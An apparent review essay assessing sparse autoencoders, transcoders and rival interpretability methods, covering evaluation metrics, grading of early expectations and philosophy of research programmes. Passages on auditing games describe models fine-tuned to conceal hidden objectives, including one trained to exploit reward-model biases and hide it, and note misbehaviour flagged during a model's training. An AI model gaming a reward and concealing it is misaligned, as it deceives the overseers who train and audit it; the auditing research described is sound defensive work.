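Transcoders keep all four core assumptions of SAE research, including that each feature is a single direction and that few features are active at once. If those assumptions are wrong, predicting an MLP's output instead of reconstructing an activation will not correct them. Feature absorption, feature splitting and unexplained error have all reappeared in transcoders. When Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research, it thought transcoders had much the same prospects as SAEs, although it later released transcoders for others to use.

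Error nodes can also protect the method from failure, because a graph that includes them always reproduces the original answer, however little its latents explain. Fixing attention can do the same by removing a hard part of the problem before the analysis begins. If researchers then publish the quarter of cases that make sense and treat the rest as problems for better tools to solve, no single prompt can count as evidence against the method.

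This criticism is only partly fair. Error nodes make the method's failures visible, and Ameisen and colleagues report how much influence passes through them. The critics have a better case when someone treats a graph as a complete account of an answer, or concludes that a model is safe because a latent is absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn against the second mistake, writing that using their method and finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is not dangerous.

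### A conditional verdict

On present evidence, transcoders and attribution graphs are an advance in generating testable explanations, and a partial repair of SAEs as a way to find a model's real units. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments meet Lakatos's requirement that some new predictions come true. They support the weak core, which is only the claim that a short list of directions is a useful approximation. *Sparse Transformer* gives encouraging results for the strong core in a model built to be sparse, but nobody has shown the same in an ordinary model.

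The verdict would be more favourable if researchers predicted the effects of interventions before running them, on randomly chosen prompts, and their predictions were clearly better than those from simpler methods, such as graphs made from neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons on their measures, but also expected neuron graphs to produce plenty of insights. The verdict would also improve if separately trained transcoders produced the same explanation of a prompt, or if larger dictionaries reduced the error without making long chains of effects less accurate.

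The case for progress would weaken if the published successes depended on the choice of layer and steering strength, or if random groups of latents often had similar effects. It would also weaken if researchers could still explain only about a quarter of prompts as transcoders grew and attention methods improved, because new graphs would then just add examples of what the method could already do in 2025.

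## How has the standard of success changed?

SAE researchers have never agreed on a measure of success. In most machine learning, a single number, such as the error on new data, shows whether a method is improving. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent in 2023 and reported finding nothing satisfactory. Researchers have since judged SAEs by human ratings, automatic scores, reconstruction error, practical tasks and audits. SAEs have done much better by some of these standards than others, so part of the disagreement about them is over which standard to use.

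### Human judgement

Bricken and colleagues first tried a measure from information theory, which ranked SAEs higher the less total information there was in the autoencoder and the data. But it could rank an SAE with hundreds of active latents per token above a much sparser one, and its rankings did not generally match how interpretable the latents seemed.

The team then relied on rougher guides. They read examples, checked how many latents fired and how often, measured reconstruction error, and experimented on toy models whose features they knew. They trusted human judgement more than any metric, so Jermyn rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which.

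Ratings like his are slow to produce, and he rated only 162 latents and neurons. They also depend on how closely the rater looks, since the team sometimes understood a latent only after examining it further. A high rating shows that a person can make sense of a latent, but the latent may still not match any single feature of the model.

### Auto-interpretation, step by step

Auto-interpretation replaces the human rater with a language model. Steven Bills and co-workers at OpenAI introduced it in 2023, and SAE researchers soon adopted it. Smith and colleagues describe a typical version:

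1. Collect passages on which the latent fires most strongly, passages from each range of weaker activity, and random passages on which it does not fire.
2. Ask a language model to describe the kind of text that makes the latent fire.
3. Give the model a set of passages without their activation values. Ask it to estimate, on a coarse scale, the latent's highest activation in each.
4. Compare the estimates with the true values using Spearman's rank correlation.

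If there are no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6(d_1² + … + d_n²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of passages and d_i is the difference between passage i's true rank and its estimated rank. If the model ranks five passages correctly except for swapping the top two, the score is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Random guesses average zero. Bricken and colleagues scored individual tokens instead, with 540 predictions per latent.

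*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the score for a latent's description depends on the test passages as well as on the latent. Some researchers test only whether a judge can use the description to predict if the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither. If it contains neither, a description that mentions only Socrates would score perfectly, because the judge would correctly predict that the latent never fires in the sample.

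Estimating activation strength on a coarse scale has a different flaw. It can hide most of the differences that the description should explain. If a latent's highest activation is 100 but nearly all the others lie between 1 and 9, a ten-point scale puts almost all of them in the lowest band.

Zhang and Wang instead ask the judge to rank three passages, one from each of the latent's low, middle and high activation ranges. The score is the share of questions in which the judge puts all three in the right order, so guessing gives about 17%. To check the method, they took 80 artificial latents and wrote a false description of each that reversed its middle and high activations. Their test scored the true description higher for all 80 latents, compared with 67 for the coarse scale and at most 22 for yes-or-no tests. But the judge is still a language model, and Zhang and Wang acknowledge that it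 can make mistakes.

### How an average can mislead

Researchers usually report the average score across an SAE's latents, which can mislead. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a hypothetical SAE for N-dimensional activations, in which N latents do all the reconstruction and every other latent fires only on one specific pair of words. The word-pair latents are easy to describe, and enough of them will make the average high, even though nearly everything the SAE reconstructs passes through latents that nobody understands.

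Suppose the SAE has 100,000 latents and N is 1,000. If the 99,000 word-pair latents score 0.9 and the other 1,000 score 0.1, the plain average is 0.89.

Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average weighted by firing frequency:

(p_1 s_1 + … + p_m s_m) / (p_1 + … + p_m)

Here s_i is the score of latent i and p_i is the share of tokens on which it fires. The result is the expected score of the latent responsible for a firing picked at random from all firings. If each word-pair latent fires on one token in 100,000 and each of the others on half of all tokens, the weighted average is about 0.10.

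In this example, the problem would show up in L0, because about 500 latents fire on each token. A milder case is harder to notice. If 50 latents fire on a typical token, always including the same 10 uninterpretable ones, the plain average is still about 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.74.

Weighting also makes the score depend more on the choice of text, because a latent that fires often in chat may rarely fire in a novel, and it treats weak and strong activations the same. Zhang and Wang therefore group latents by their average share of the total activation on an input. Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of latents with the largest shares scored 61.8% on their ranking test, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs, but it suggests that unweighted averages slightly overstate how interpretable many SAEs are, since the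 latents that contribute most tend to be harder to interpret.

### Sparsity against reconstruction

In 2024, researchers developing new SAE designs mostly compared them by plotting reconstruction error against L0, the number of active latents. A design counted as better if it had lower error at the same L0. Gao and co-workers at OpenAI and Rajamanoharan and co-workers at Google DeepMind both used this comparison. It requires no human or language-model judge, so researchers can use it to test many designs quickly.

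Experiments on artificial data have shown that an SAE can do well on this measure even when it has learned the wrong directions. An SAE can also contain hidden duplicates. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia 160M, one for "the" and one for possessives such as "whose". The latents fired 316 and 57 times in a sample but only 7 times together, so they looked like separate concepts. But their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its predictions. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, and neither L0 nor the reconstruction error reveals it.

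Different standards can also give conflicting results for the same SAE. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs on chat data, and in one version they first reset some of the latents. Resetting them could lower the auto-interpretation score, but the SAE still became better at detecting harmful requests.

### Downstream tasks

By 2025, several groups were comparing SAEs with strong baselines on downstream tasks. Smith and colleagues wanted a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and where SAEs might have an advantage. Such a test can show that an SAE is no help in practice even when its latents are readable and its error is low.

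The team found the results unexpectedly hard to interpret. An SAE may succeed only because the task was carefully chosen, or fail only because the task did not suit SAEs. It may also succeed for reasons other than those researchers had in mind, and even several successes may not justify the cost of training it.

Results can also depend heavily on the details of the test. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 study of how Gemma 2 2B classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The study's method improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 37.2 points with one prompt template and by 3.0 points with another.

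### Null baselines and audits

A null baseline is the score a method gets when there is nothing meaningful to find. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried a version of this by training an SAE on a model whose weights they had shuffled. When they read the latents, they found that many fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file", and they could make little sense of the others. Later studies of random models and partly random SAEs found that common scores often failed to distinguish them as clearly from fully trained ones. Heap and colleagues therefore want randomised baselines to become routine, along with measures of how abstract latents are. A null baseline can show that a score is uninformative, but beating it does not prove that the latents are correct.

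Audits test whether a tool helps someone find a problem. In an auditing game, researchers usually fine-tune a model to have an objective or habit and to conceal it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual score as uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it. *AuditBench* (2026) uses an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and includes SAEs among its tools. The investigator examines each model 16 times with each set of tools. If it succeeded in 8 runs without an SAE and 10 with one, the uplift would be 12.5 percentage points. With only 16 runs, a success rate near 50% can easily vary that much by chance, so researchers need to average over many models.

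Uplift is close to what people want from a discovery tool, but it depends on the investigator's skill as well as the tool. *Would this change your answer?* adds that results can vary with how researchers implanted the hidden behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

Zhang and Wang think researchers have added metrics without agreeing on what an SAE is for. They compare these metrics to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to make planetary theory fit observations. The comparison seems a little unfair, because epicycles protected a theory from failed predictions, whereas null baselines and downstream tests have exposed failures that earlier scores missed.

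### Did the critics move the goalposts?

SAEs were meant to help people understand models, but in 2023 SAE researchers also proposed using them for detection and steering. It therefore seems fair to test them on those uses, including how well they classify prompts. The critics added the requirement that SAEs beat simpler methods, which is reasonable for a practical tool because an SAE takes far more effort to train than a linear probe.

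A stronger objection concerns the choice of tasks. One commenter on Google DeepMind's March 2025 post saw no strong reason to expect any interpretability method to help with such tasks, and thought researchers had shown bad judgement in choosing applications. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that people can readily detect from behaviour. Harmful requests are similar, because people can recognise them by reading and label enough of them to train a probe. Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, so the result still counts against their reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about problems for which nobody has labels.

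Practical tests can also check whether researchers have understood something. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that solving a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, is evidence that an insight is real. By this argument, success is stronger evidence than failure. It would be hard to dismiss an SAE's latents as meaningless if the SAE exposed a hidden objective that every other method had missed, but the latents may still describe the model correctly even if a probe beats the SAE at spotting harmful prompts.

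Barez, Haklay and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 study, defends the more ambitious goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He sees progress in the discovery of simpler circuits that are still faithful to the model. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that interpretability has disadvantages that black-box methods avoid. If researchers judge both by the same benchmark, the work that survives may be whatever raised the score, even if it didn't produce understanding.

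This is a real risk, but people who reject practical tests still need a way to find out if they are wrong. Readable latents and low reconstruction error have not been enough for this. Faithfulness is a more demanding standard, though researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability is not only about analysis, and that the best techniques tend to be ones people can use directly to improve models. He also thinks interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than people in other areas of AI, but denies that their field is in worse shape. If he is right, the frequent changes of standard are partly a sign of healthy self-criticism. But Potts also thinks this self-criticism came late, because most negative results had little effect until influential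 SAE researchers also expressed doubts.

### Did the defenders?

Some of the dispute arises because people draw conclusions about one kind of success from tests of another. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four:

- Recoverability: does the method find a known structure?
- Semantic interpretability: do descriptions of latents make accurate predictions?
- Mechanistic faithfulness: does an explanation identify computations that the original model uses?
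- Behavioural utility: does the method succeed at a stated task?

Auto-interpretation mainly tests the second, and downstream tasks mainly test the fourth, so an SAE can pass one kind of test and fail the other without contradiction. Utility also depends on the task. Information about a text's language helps with controlling a model's output language but hinders a search engine that should match meanings across languages.

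After the negative results on known concepts, Peng and colleagues defended SAEs as tools for discovering unknown ones. Discovery had been an aim from the start, so anyone who now defends SAEs only on that ground is keeping part of the original standard and dropping the rest. Auditing games can test this narrower claim by checking whether investigators find more with an SAE than without one.

The critics had made much the same distinction three months before Peng and colleagues' paper. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were particularly excited about using SAEs to explore mysterious failures in models, and they also counted hypothesis generation from labelled text as an encouraging sign.

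## Which predictions and expectations came true?

The standards for judging SAEs keep changing, so it is easy to grade early research by tests that nobody had proposed when it was published. This is less of a problem for novel predictions, which are judged by whether SAEs led to findings that their training did not build in. The seven expectations from 2023 and 2024 are harder to grade fairly, so grading them requires some rules.

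### Effects that match a latent's label

If a latent stands for a concept that the model uses, changing the latent should change the output in a way that fits its label. Bricken and colleagues made this a condition for a useful decomposition, but they published it together with their results, so it was not a public forecast. It was still a use-novel test, meaning that its results were not used to form the hypothesis. The prediction held for the latents for Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. Experiments by Arad and colleagues and by Hoang and colleagues showed that it does not hold in general.

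Bricken and colleagues noted that latents could in theory reflect structure in the training text rather than how the model works. The effect of removing the Arabic latent is good evidence against that. But a simpler method can pass the same kind of test, as difference-in-means did on AxBench. The successes therefore support the assumption that models represent concepts as directions more than they support the SAE's way of finding those directions.

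### Similar latents in separately trained models

If features exist beyond a single model, separately trained models should have similar latents. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they would expect this similarity if models literally stored a finite set of features in superposition. In their two one-layer models, latents matched better across models than neurons did. The gap may be exaggerated, because each latent had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512.

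Anthropic's announcement called the features "largely universal between different models". The paper was more careful. It compared two models with the same architecture and training text, and called this "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for".

Matched latents could also appear to have quite different effects. The two Arabic latents fired in much the same places, but their output weights, which show how much a latent promotes or suppresses each possible next token, correlated at only 0.23. Another pair fired on abbreviated journal names in citations, and their activity correlated at 0.98, but their output weights correlated negatively. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and their other weights seem to be interference. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each latent's activity by its effect on the token that actually came next, the matched latents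 largely agreed.

Structure in the data could explain much of this. Two models given the same text both receive Arabic script as a distinct group of tokens, and an SAE might find that group in each model whether or not the model uses it. Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs can find easily described latents even in random models. A useful control would be to match latents between two random models and measure how much better the latents of two trained models match.

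Comparisons between different families of models have given mixed results. In 2024, Lan and co-workers matched latents between SAEs trained separately on different language models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such matching pairs only a minority of latents. But Lan and co-workers also found that the spaces spanned by the latents were similar across models, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Similarly, when researchers retrain an SAE on a single model, the spaces recur more reliably than the individual latents.

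### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first cut the text into short pieces that all four could represent exactly. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four.

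The models choose the active latents by a kind of vote. If a_m is the list of latent strengths for model m, the total vote is

a_1/‖a_1‖ + a_2/‖a_2‖ + a_3/‖a_3‖ + a_4/‖a_4‖

and the SAE keeps the k latents with the highest totals. Dividing by the length of each list stops a model with large activations from outvoting the others. Suppose two models have strengths of (30, 40, 0) and (0, 3, 4), and k is 2. The scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so the second and third latents win. Without scaling, the totals would be (30, 43, 4), and the second model's strongest latent would lose. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents alone, so that each model can later use the dictionary without the others.

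The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately. Latent strengths computed from Llama's activations explained 74.6% of the variance in Qwen's activations, compared with 79.8% for strengths computed from Qwen's own activations. When latents were selected using each model's activations alone, the correlations between models were 1.8 times as high as for separately trained SAEs whose latents were matched afterwards.

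This is weaker evidence of universal features than it may seem, because the training loss rewards each model's latent strengths for reconstructing the other models' activations. The result also depends on how latents are chosen. An earlier method, SPARC, gave higher correlations than SharedSAE when latents were chosen by a vote across the models, but lower ones when they were chosen using each model alone. The transfer of descriptions between models is closer to a novel finding, since Ognev and colleagues did not train for it directly. However, they scored mainly descriptions that had already passed a clarity test, and all four models were given the same text. They claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

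### Languages and images

Templeton and colleagues reported that many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, respond to the same concept in different languages and in images. The images were an independent test, because the SAE was trained only on text. The result was somewhat expected, because Goh and colleagues had already found neurons in an image-and-text model that responded to regions of the world, and Bricken and colleagues had noticed similar latents in their one-layer model.

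A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and a Japanese sentence about it have almost nothing in common on the surface, so structure in the data is a poor explanation for the connection between them, and the model itself must have learned it. Researchers may not have needed an SAE to discover this, since Goh and co-workers did something similar with neurons.

Not all latents generalise across languages. The "living room" latent that Kantamneni and colleagues tested did not activate on the French phrase, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports latents tied to particular languages. A latent for a single language is not a fault if the model represents that language separately. The examples confirm that some latents work across languages, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how many.

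### The arrangement of latents

The geometry of the latents is the one case where researchers had published a fairly clear expectation in advance, and it was wrong. Based on the toy models of 2022, Anthropic's team expected interference to push features apart and spread their directions roughly evenly. Bricken and colleagues instead found tight clusters of related latents. They suggested that latents with similar effects on the output need similar directions. For example, two latents for full stops in different kinds of text would both make a space and a capital letter more likely to follow. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the clusters.

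They also suggested in 2023 that some features might have more than one dimension. A year later, Engels, Michaud and colleagues supported this by finding circular features for days and months. The calendar is also circular in the training text, but the text alone cannot explain why moving a point on the circle changes the model's answers. This successful prediction also somewhat weakened the programme's hard core.

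Another conjecture was that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of it. If so, repeated runs should at least agree on much of the summary. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of closely matching one in another run. That is much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions. Many latents were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. Given only the latents' descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

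More training data also increases agreement between SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a strict match was 2% for an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, 17% for 25 million and 29% for 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to its final level. These figures show that some disagreement comes from too little data. They do not show that separate full-length runs would agree, because an SAE naturally becomes more like the reference as its training becomes more similar. The evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes the conjecture of an idealised set, though Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition and not a complete list of what the model uses.

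### Rules for grading the seven expectations

The scorecard below grades each claim by comparing what the researchers wrote, including their hedges, with outcomes as of October 2026. One good demonstration can be enough to support a claim that SAEs "could" help with something, but a claim about reliability or completeness needs more evidence. A poor grade does not mean that the researchers were unreasonable, since many of them described hopes, not forecasts.

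Enthusiasm in the press or among other researchers doesn't count as a prediction here. The blog post by agarriga attributes much of the excitement of 2024 to Neel Nanda's enthusiasm and the many young researchers he mentored. Golden Gate Claude added to the excitement, though the paper behind that demonstration made far more cautious claims.

To limit hindsight bias, later evidence counts only if it bears on what the researchers originally hoped for. It would be unfair to say SAEs failed at monitoring just because linear probes do better, since nobody had promised that SAEs would beat them. Comparing SAEs with other methods is fairer for steering, because Templeton and colleagues raised that comparison themselves.

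"Partly met" means the hope came true in a weaker form or only in some cases. "Not met" means the best evidence so far is against it, and "not testable" means no evidence could settle it. The confidence column gives the estimated chance that another careful grader would reach the same verdict under these rules.

| Expectation | Verdict | Decisive evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering is the next obstacle | Not met | SAEs soon ran on very large models, but the training loss itself rewards absorption. | Medium |
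| Latents in large models are monosemantic | Partly met | Claude 3 Sonnet's latents are specific when strongly active and less so when weakly active. | Medium |
| Larger dictionaries approach full coverage | Not met | In the Gemma 2 layers studied most closely, nonlinear error stayed about the same as dictionaries grew. | High |
| Latents allow monitoring | Partly met | Latents flagged real misbehaviour during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, but missed its concern about a grader. | Medium |
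| Latents allow precise steering | Partly met | SAE latents can steer a model, but scored at most 0.165 on AxBench, compared with 0.894 for prompting. | Medium |
| Researchers build circuits from latents | Met | Replacing Texas latents with California ones changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "Sacramento". | Medium |
| SAEs help to make AI safer | Partly met | Anthropic fixed some training problems that SAE monitoring had helped to reveal. | Low |

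### Where a fair grader could differ

Anthropic expected in October 2023 that engineering would be the next main obstacle to interpreting large models. Whether that came true depends on the word "next". The expectation could be called met in a literal sense, because scaling up was the next obstacle and two companies had overcome it by June 2024. But large models remained largely uninterpreted after the engineering succeeded, and there was still a scientific problem to solve, since Templeton and colleagues reported in May 2024 that they had no gold-standard way to assess an SAE.

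Whether latents are monosemantic depends partly on whether weak activations count. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming latents after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Suppose a latent fires 80 times at strength 1 on other subjects and 20 times at strength 20 on the bridge. Only 20% of its activations are about the bridge, but they make up 83% of its total activation strength (400 of 480). Bricken and colleagues argued that strong activations matter more because they have larger effects on the output. This follows almost directly from the design of a one-layer model, but they admitted that for larger models the argument rests on conjecture. Anyone using a latent as a detector also has to deal with its weak activations.

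A stricter grader could call coverage untested, because Templeton and colleagues had said that achieving it would require much more efficient algorithms, and nobody has trained an SAE with the billions of latents that rare concepts may require. The fitted error curves suggest that an SAE of that size would be unlikely to succeed, but this is an extrapolation.

A grader who considers only the hope of reliably knowing whether a model is lying would grade monitoring "not met". Steering is "met" if making a model talk about a bridge is enough, "partly met" if the question is whether SAEs made some edits easier, and "not met" if they have to beat prompting. Circuits could drop to "partly met", because the best examples use transcoders and cover only a minority of prompts. But "met" seems fairer, because the original wording was that SAEs "could" help, and connecting latents into circuits was the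 natural extension of the method.

The verdict on safety is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues hoped for enumerative safety, which needs a complete list of features and is still far off. Anthropic's monitoring gives some support to the more general hope that sparse autoencoders would make models safer, but a comparison with other tools might show that Anthropic would have found the same problems without them.

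### How the researchers judged it later

Some of those who raised these hopes have since revised them. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 paper, described a crisis in SAE research in 2025. Neel Nanda, who replicated the one-layer results, is on the Google DeepMind team that cut back its SAE research. Leo Gao, however, has kept the more ambitious goal of full understanding.

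In the work discussed here, Anthropic does not give a comparable verdict on its 2023 expectations, but its choices suggest a mixed one. It moved to transcoders for tracing circuits and kept SAEs for monitoring. agarriga, who missed the excitement of 2024 and got no help from SAEs in their own research, thinks people who now say that SAEs don't work are overcorrecting.

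## How long should the programme be supported, and what are its rivals?

Lakatos offers some support to people who think researchers are giving up on SAEs too soon. He thought that a degenerating programme could recover, and that scientists have an objective reason to drop it only when a rival explains its successes and predicts more. For example, Prout's claim about atomic weights looked false for much of the nineteenth century, until chemists discovered isotopes. By this standard, critics of SAEs need to offer a better alternative as well as point out faults.

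### Patience without a time limit

In the same 1970 volume as Lakatos's essay, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that this advice rules nothing out. If a programme can always recover, a scientist who stays with it never breaks a rule, however bad the results become. A time limit would rule some choices out, but any limit seems arbitrary, because it is hard to say why waiting three years would be reasonable and waiting four would not.

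Lakatos replied that he was judging programmes, not telling scientists what to do. He thought people could stay with a degenerating programme if they were honest about its record, but that journals could then reject their papers and foundations could refuse to fund them. Funders therefore still have to decide when to stop supporting a programme.

Feyerabend's objection applies to SAE research because researchers always have something left to try. After a bad result, they can suggest a larger dictionary, more data or a new training loss, and some of these suggestions have worked. They also have less time than Prout's followers. Chemists lost little by waiting for the discovery of isotopes, but an interpretability method that matures too late to make the AI systems it was meant for safer has failed at that task, even if its theory turns out to be right.

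### Dividing researchers among programmes

Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who each choose the most promising programme can leave science as a whole worse off. Suppose ten teams can work on programme A or programme B. A has a 50% chance of success with all ten teams and 46% with seven, and B has a 20% chance with three. If every team picks the better bet, all ten choose A, and the chance of success is 50%. If seven work on A and three on B, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

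1 − (0.54 × 0.80) = 0.568

or about 57%. The last three teams were adding only four percentage points to A, so they do more good on B.

Kitcher thought that the desire for credit could split scientists between rival programmes, because a scientist faces less competition in a less crowded one. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps to divide scientists sensibly. SAE research in 2024 doesn't fit these arguments well, since so many researchers joined at once. One possible reason is that interpretability has no clear endpoint, so a researcher could get credit for another SAE design or another set of readable latents without solving the larger problem.

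The 57% also depends on the programmes failing independently. If A and B share a false assumption, adding B helps much less. How much a rival adds therefore depends on which of the four core assumptions it keeps: that models represent concepts as directions, that few are active at once, that researchers can find them without labels, and that people can understand them.

### Parameter decomposition

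Parameter decomposition splits up a model's weights, which carry out its calculations, while SAEs split up the results of those calculations. Lee Sharkey told Filan in episode 41 of the AXRP podcast that he moved to parameter decomposition after working on SAEs for some time and noticing conceptual and practical problems with them. He sees a deep similarity between the two methods, because both try to describe a network using as few objects as possible.

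In April 2026, Sharkey's team at the company Goodfire and its collaborators decomposed a complete, if small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Subcomponent i responds to activity along the direction v_i and writes its output along u_i. The number of subcomponents, C, can exceed the number of rows or columns in W, so the method can handle superposition. A second network estimates how much the model needs each subcomponent on each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then scales each subcomponent by a multiplier between its g and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be set anywhere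 from off to fully on. Training picks some multipliers at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible. A further penalty keeps g low.

The search for damaging combinations discourages feature splitting. Suppose one piece of a matrix, P, processes both cats and dogs. A decomposition could split it into a copy of P for cats, a copy of P for dogs, and a third piece, −P, which keeps the total equal to P. With only the cat copy on, the model handles cats correctly. But the other two pieces are supposed not to matter for cats, so training may switch on either one. Adding the dog copy doubles the output, and adding −P cancels it. Splitting P this way therefore increases the loss, whereas an SAE can often lower its loss by splitting a latent.

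Bushnaq and colleagues tested for splitting by varying the number of available subcomponents eightfold. The model always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, while the number of latents used by transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Ten months earlier, Sharkey had written in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that parameter decomposition could probably avoid both splitting and absorption. The splitting result is a confirmed prediction of the kind Lakatos wanted, although it comes from the same group and a small model, and absorption still needs a separate test.

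The method also decomposes attention, which Anthropic's attribution graphs leave unexplained. In one layer, two subcomponents work together across several attention heads to make the model attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed query subcomponents one at a time, attention to recent tokens fell sharply only when they removed the one in this pair.

However, this method also leaves error unexplained, in a different form. With every subcomponent switched on, the decomposed model predicts text as well as the original did after 82% of its training. With only the subcomponents that the method identifies as necessary, the figure falls to between 8% and 12%. The SAE with 16 million latents scored 10% on GPT-4, but it replaced activations at one layer of a much larger model, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

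The subcomponents with low g are not always unimportant either. In a search for a damaging combination of them, the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the decomposed model's was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an attacker can exploit tiny interactions that would never matter in practice, but they expect to improve on the current figure.

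Their comparisons with other methods are also mixed. At the same sparsity, the decomposition reconstructed the model's behaviour better than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective, but it had no clear lead when the objectives matched. In an editing test, the team changed one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, even though the team had picked a task that suited its own method.

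Sharkey no longer assumes that features are a network's basic units. He thinks the basic units are mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates one. This could explain why SAEs partly work, since their latents would often respond to those properties. But he still assumes that few parts are active at once and that researchers can find them without labels. He also told Filan that he had not decided whether a network has one true decomposition or whether the shortest explanation is just the one people prefer. SAE researchers have never settled this either.

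### Natural language autoencoders

Another group of researchers has replaced latents with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first becomes an activation verbaliser, which turns an activation into a short written description. The second becomes a reconstructor, which has to recover the activation from the description alone. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise

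‖h − R(z)‖²

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and some early versions learned to communicate in garbled text. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point.

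The finished systems explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. agarriga puts the usual figure for SAEs at about 80%, so describing activations in words has not clearly reduced the unexplained share. The comparison is rough, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to the same length.

The method has done better at discovery. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker, so the team looked for faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

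In a more controlled test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the tools they gave an AI agent to investigate a model. The model had been trained to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, while SAEs did not reliably help, whatever other tools the agents had. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the agents' reports cited no latent for reward-model bias, the idea that connected these habits.

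This experiment is close to the comparison that earlier claims about discovery lacked, and SAEs did badly in it. But it covered only one model with a hidden objective. The team also trained the SAE on general text, whereas the verbaliser started as a copy of the model being investigated and may have inherited some of its knowledge. Bricken and colleagues had previously found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model. When agents could search only the pretraining data, search alone was enough and the verbaliser added nothing.

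The verbaliser's main weakness is that it makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Its claims about general themes are more reliable than its claims about details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. Researchers can check claims about the passage against the text, but they have no equivalent check for claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser might also infer information that the activation doesn't contain, which is less of a risk with a simple method such as an SAE or a linear probe.

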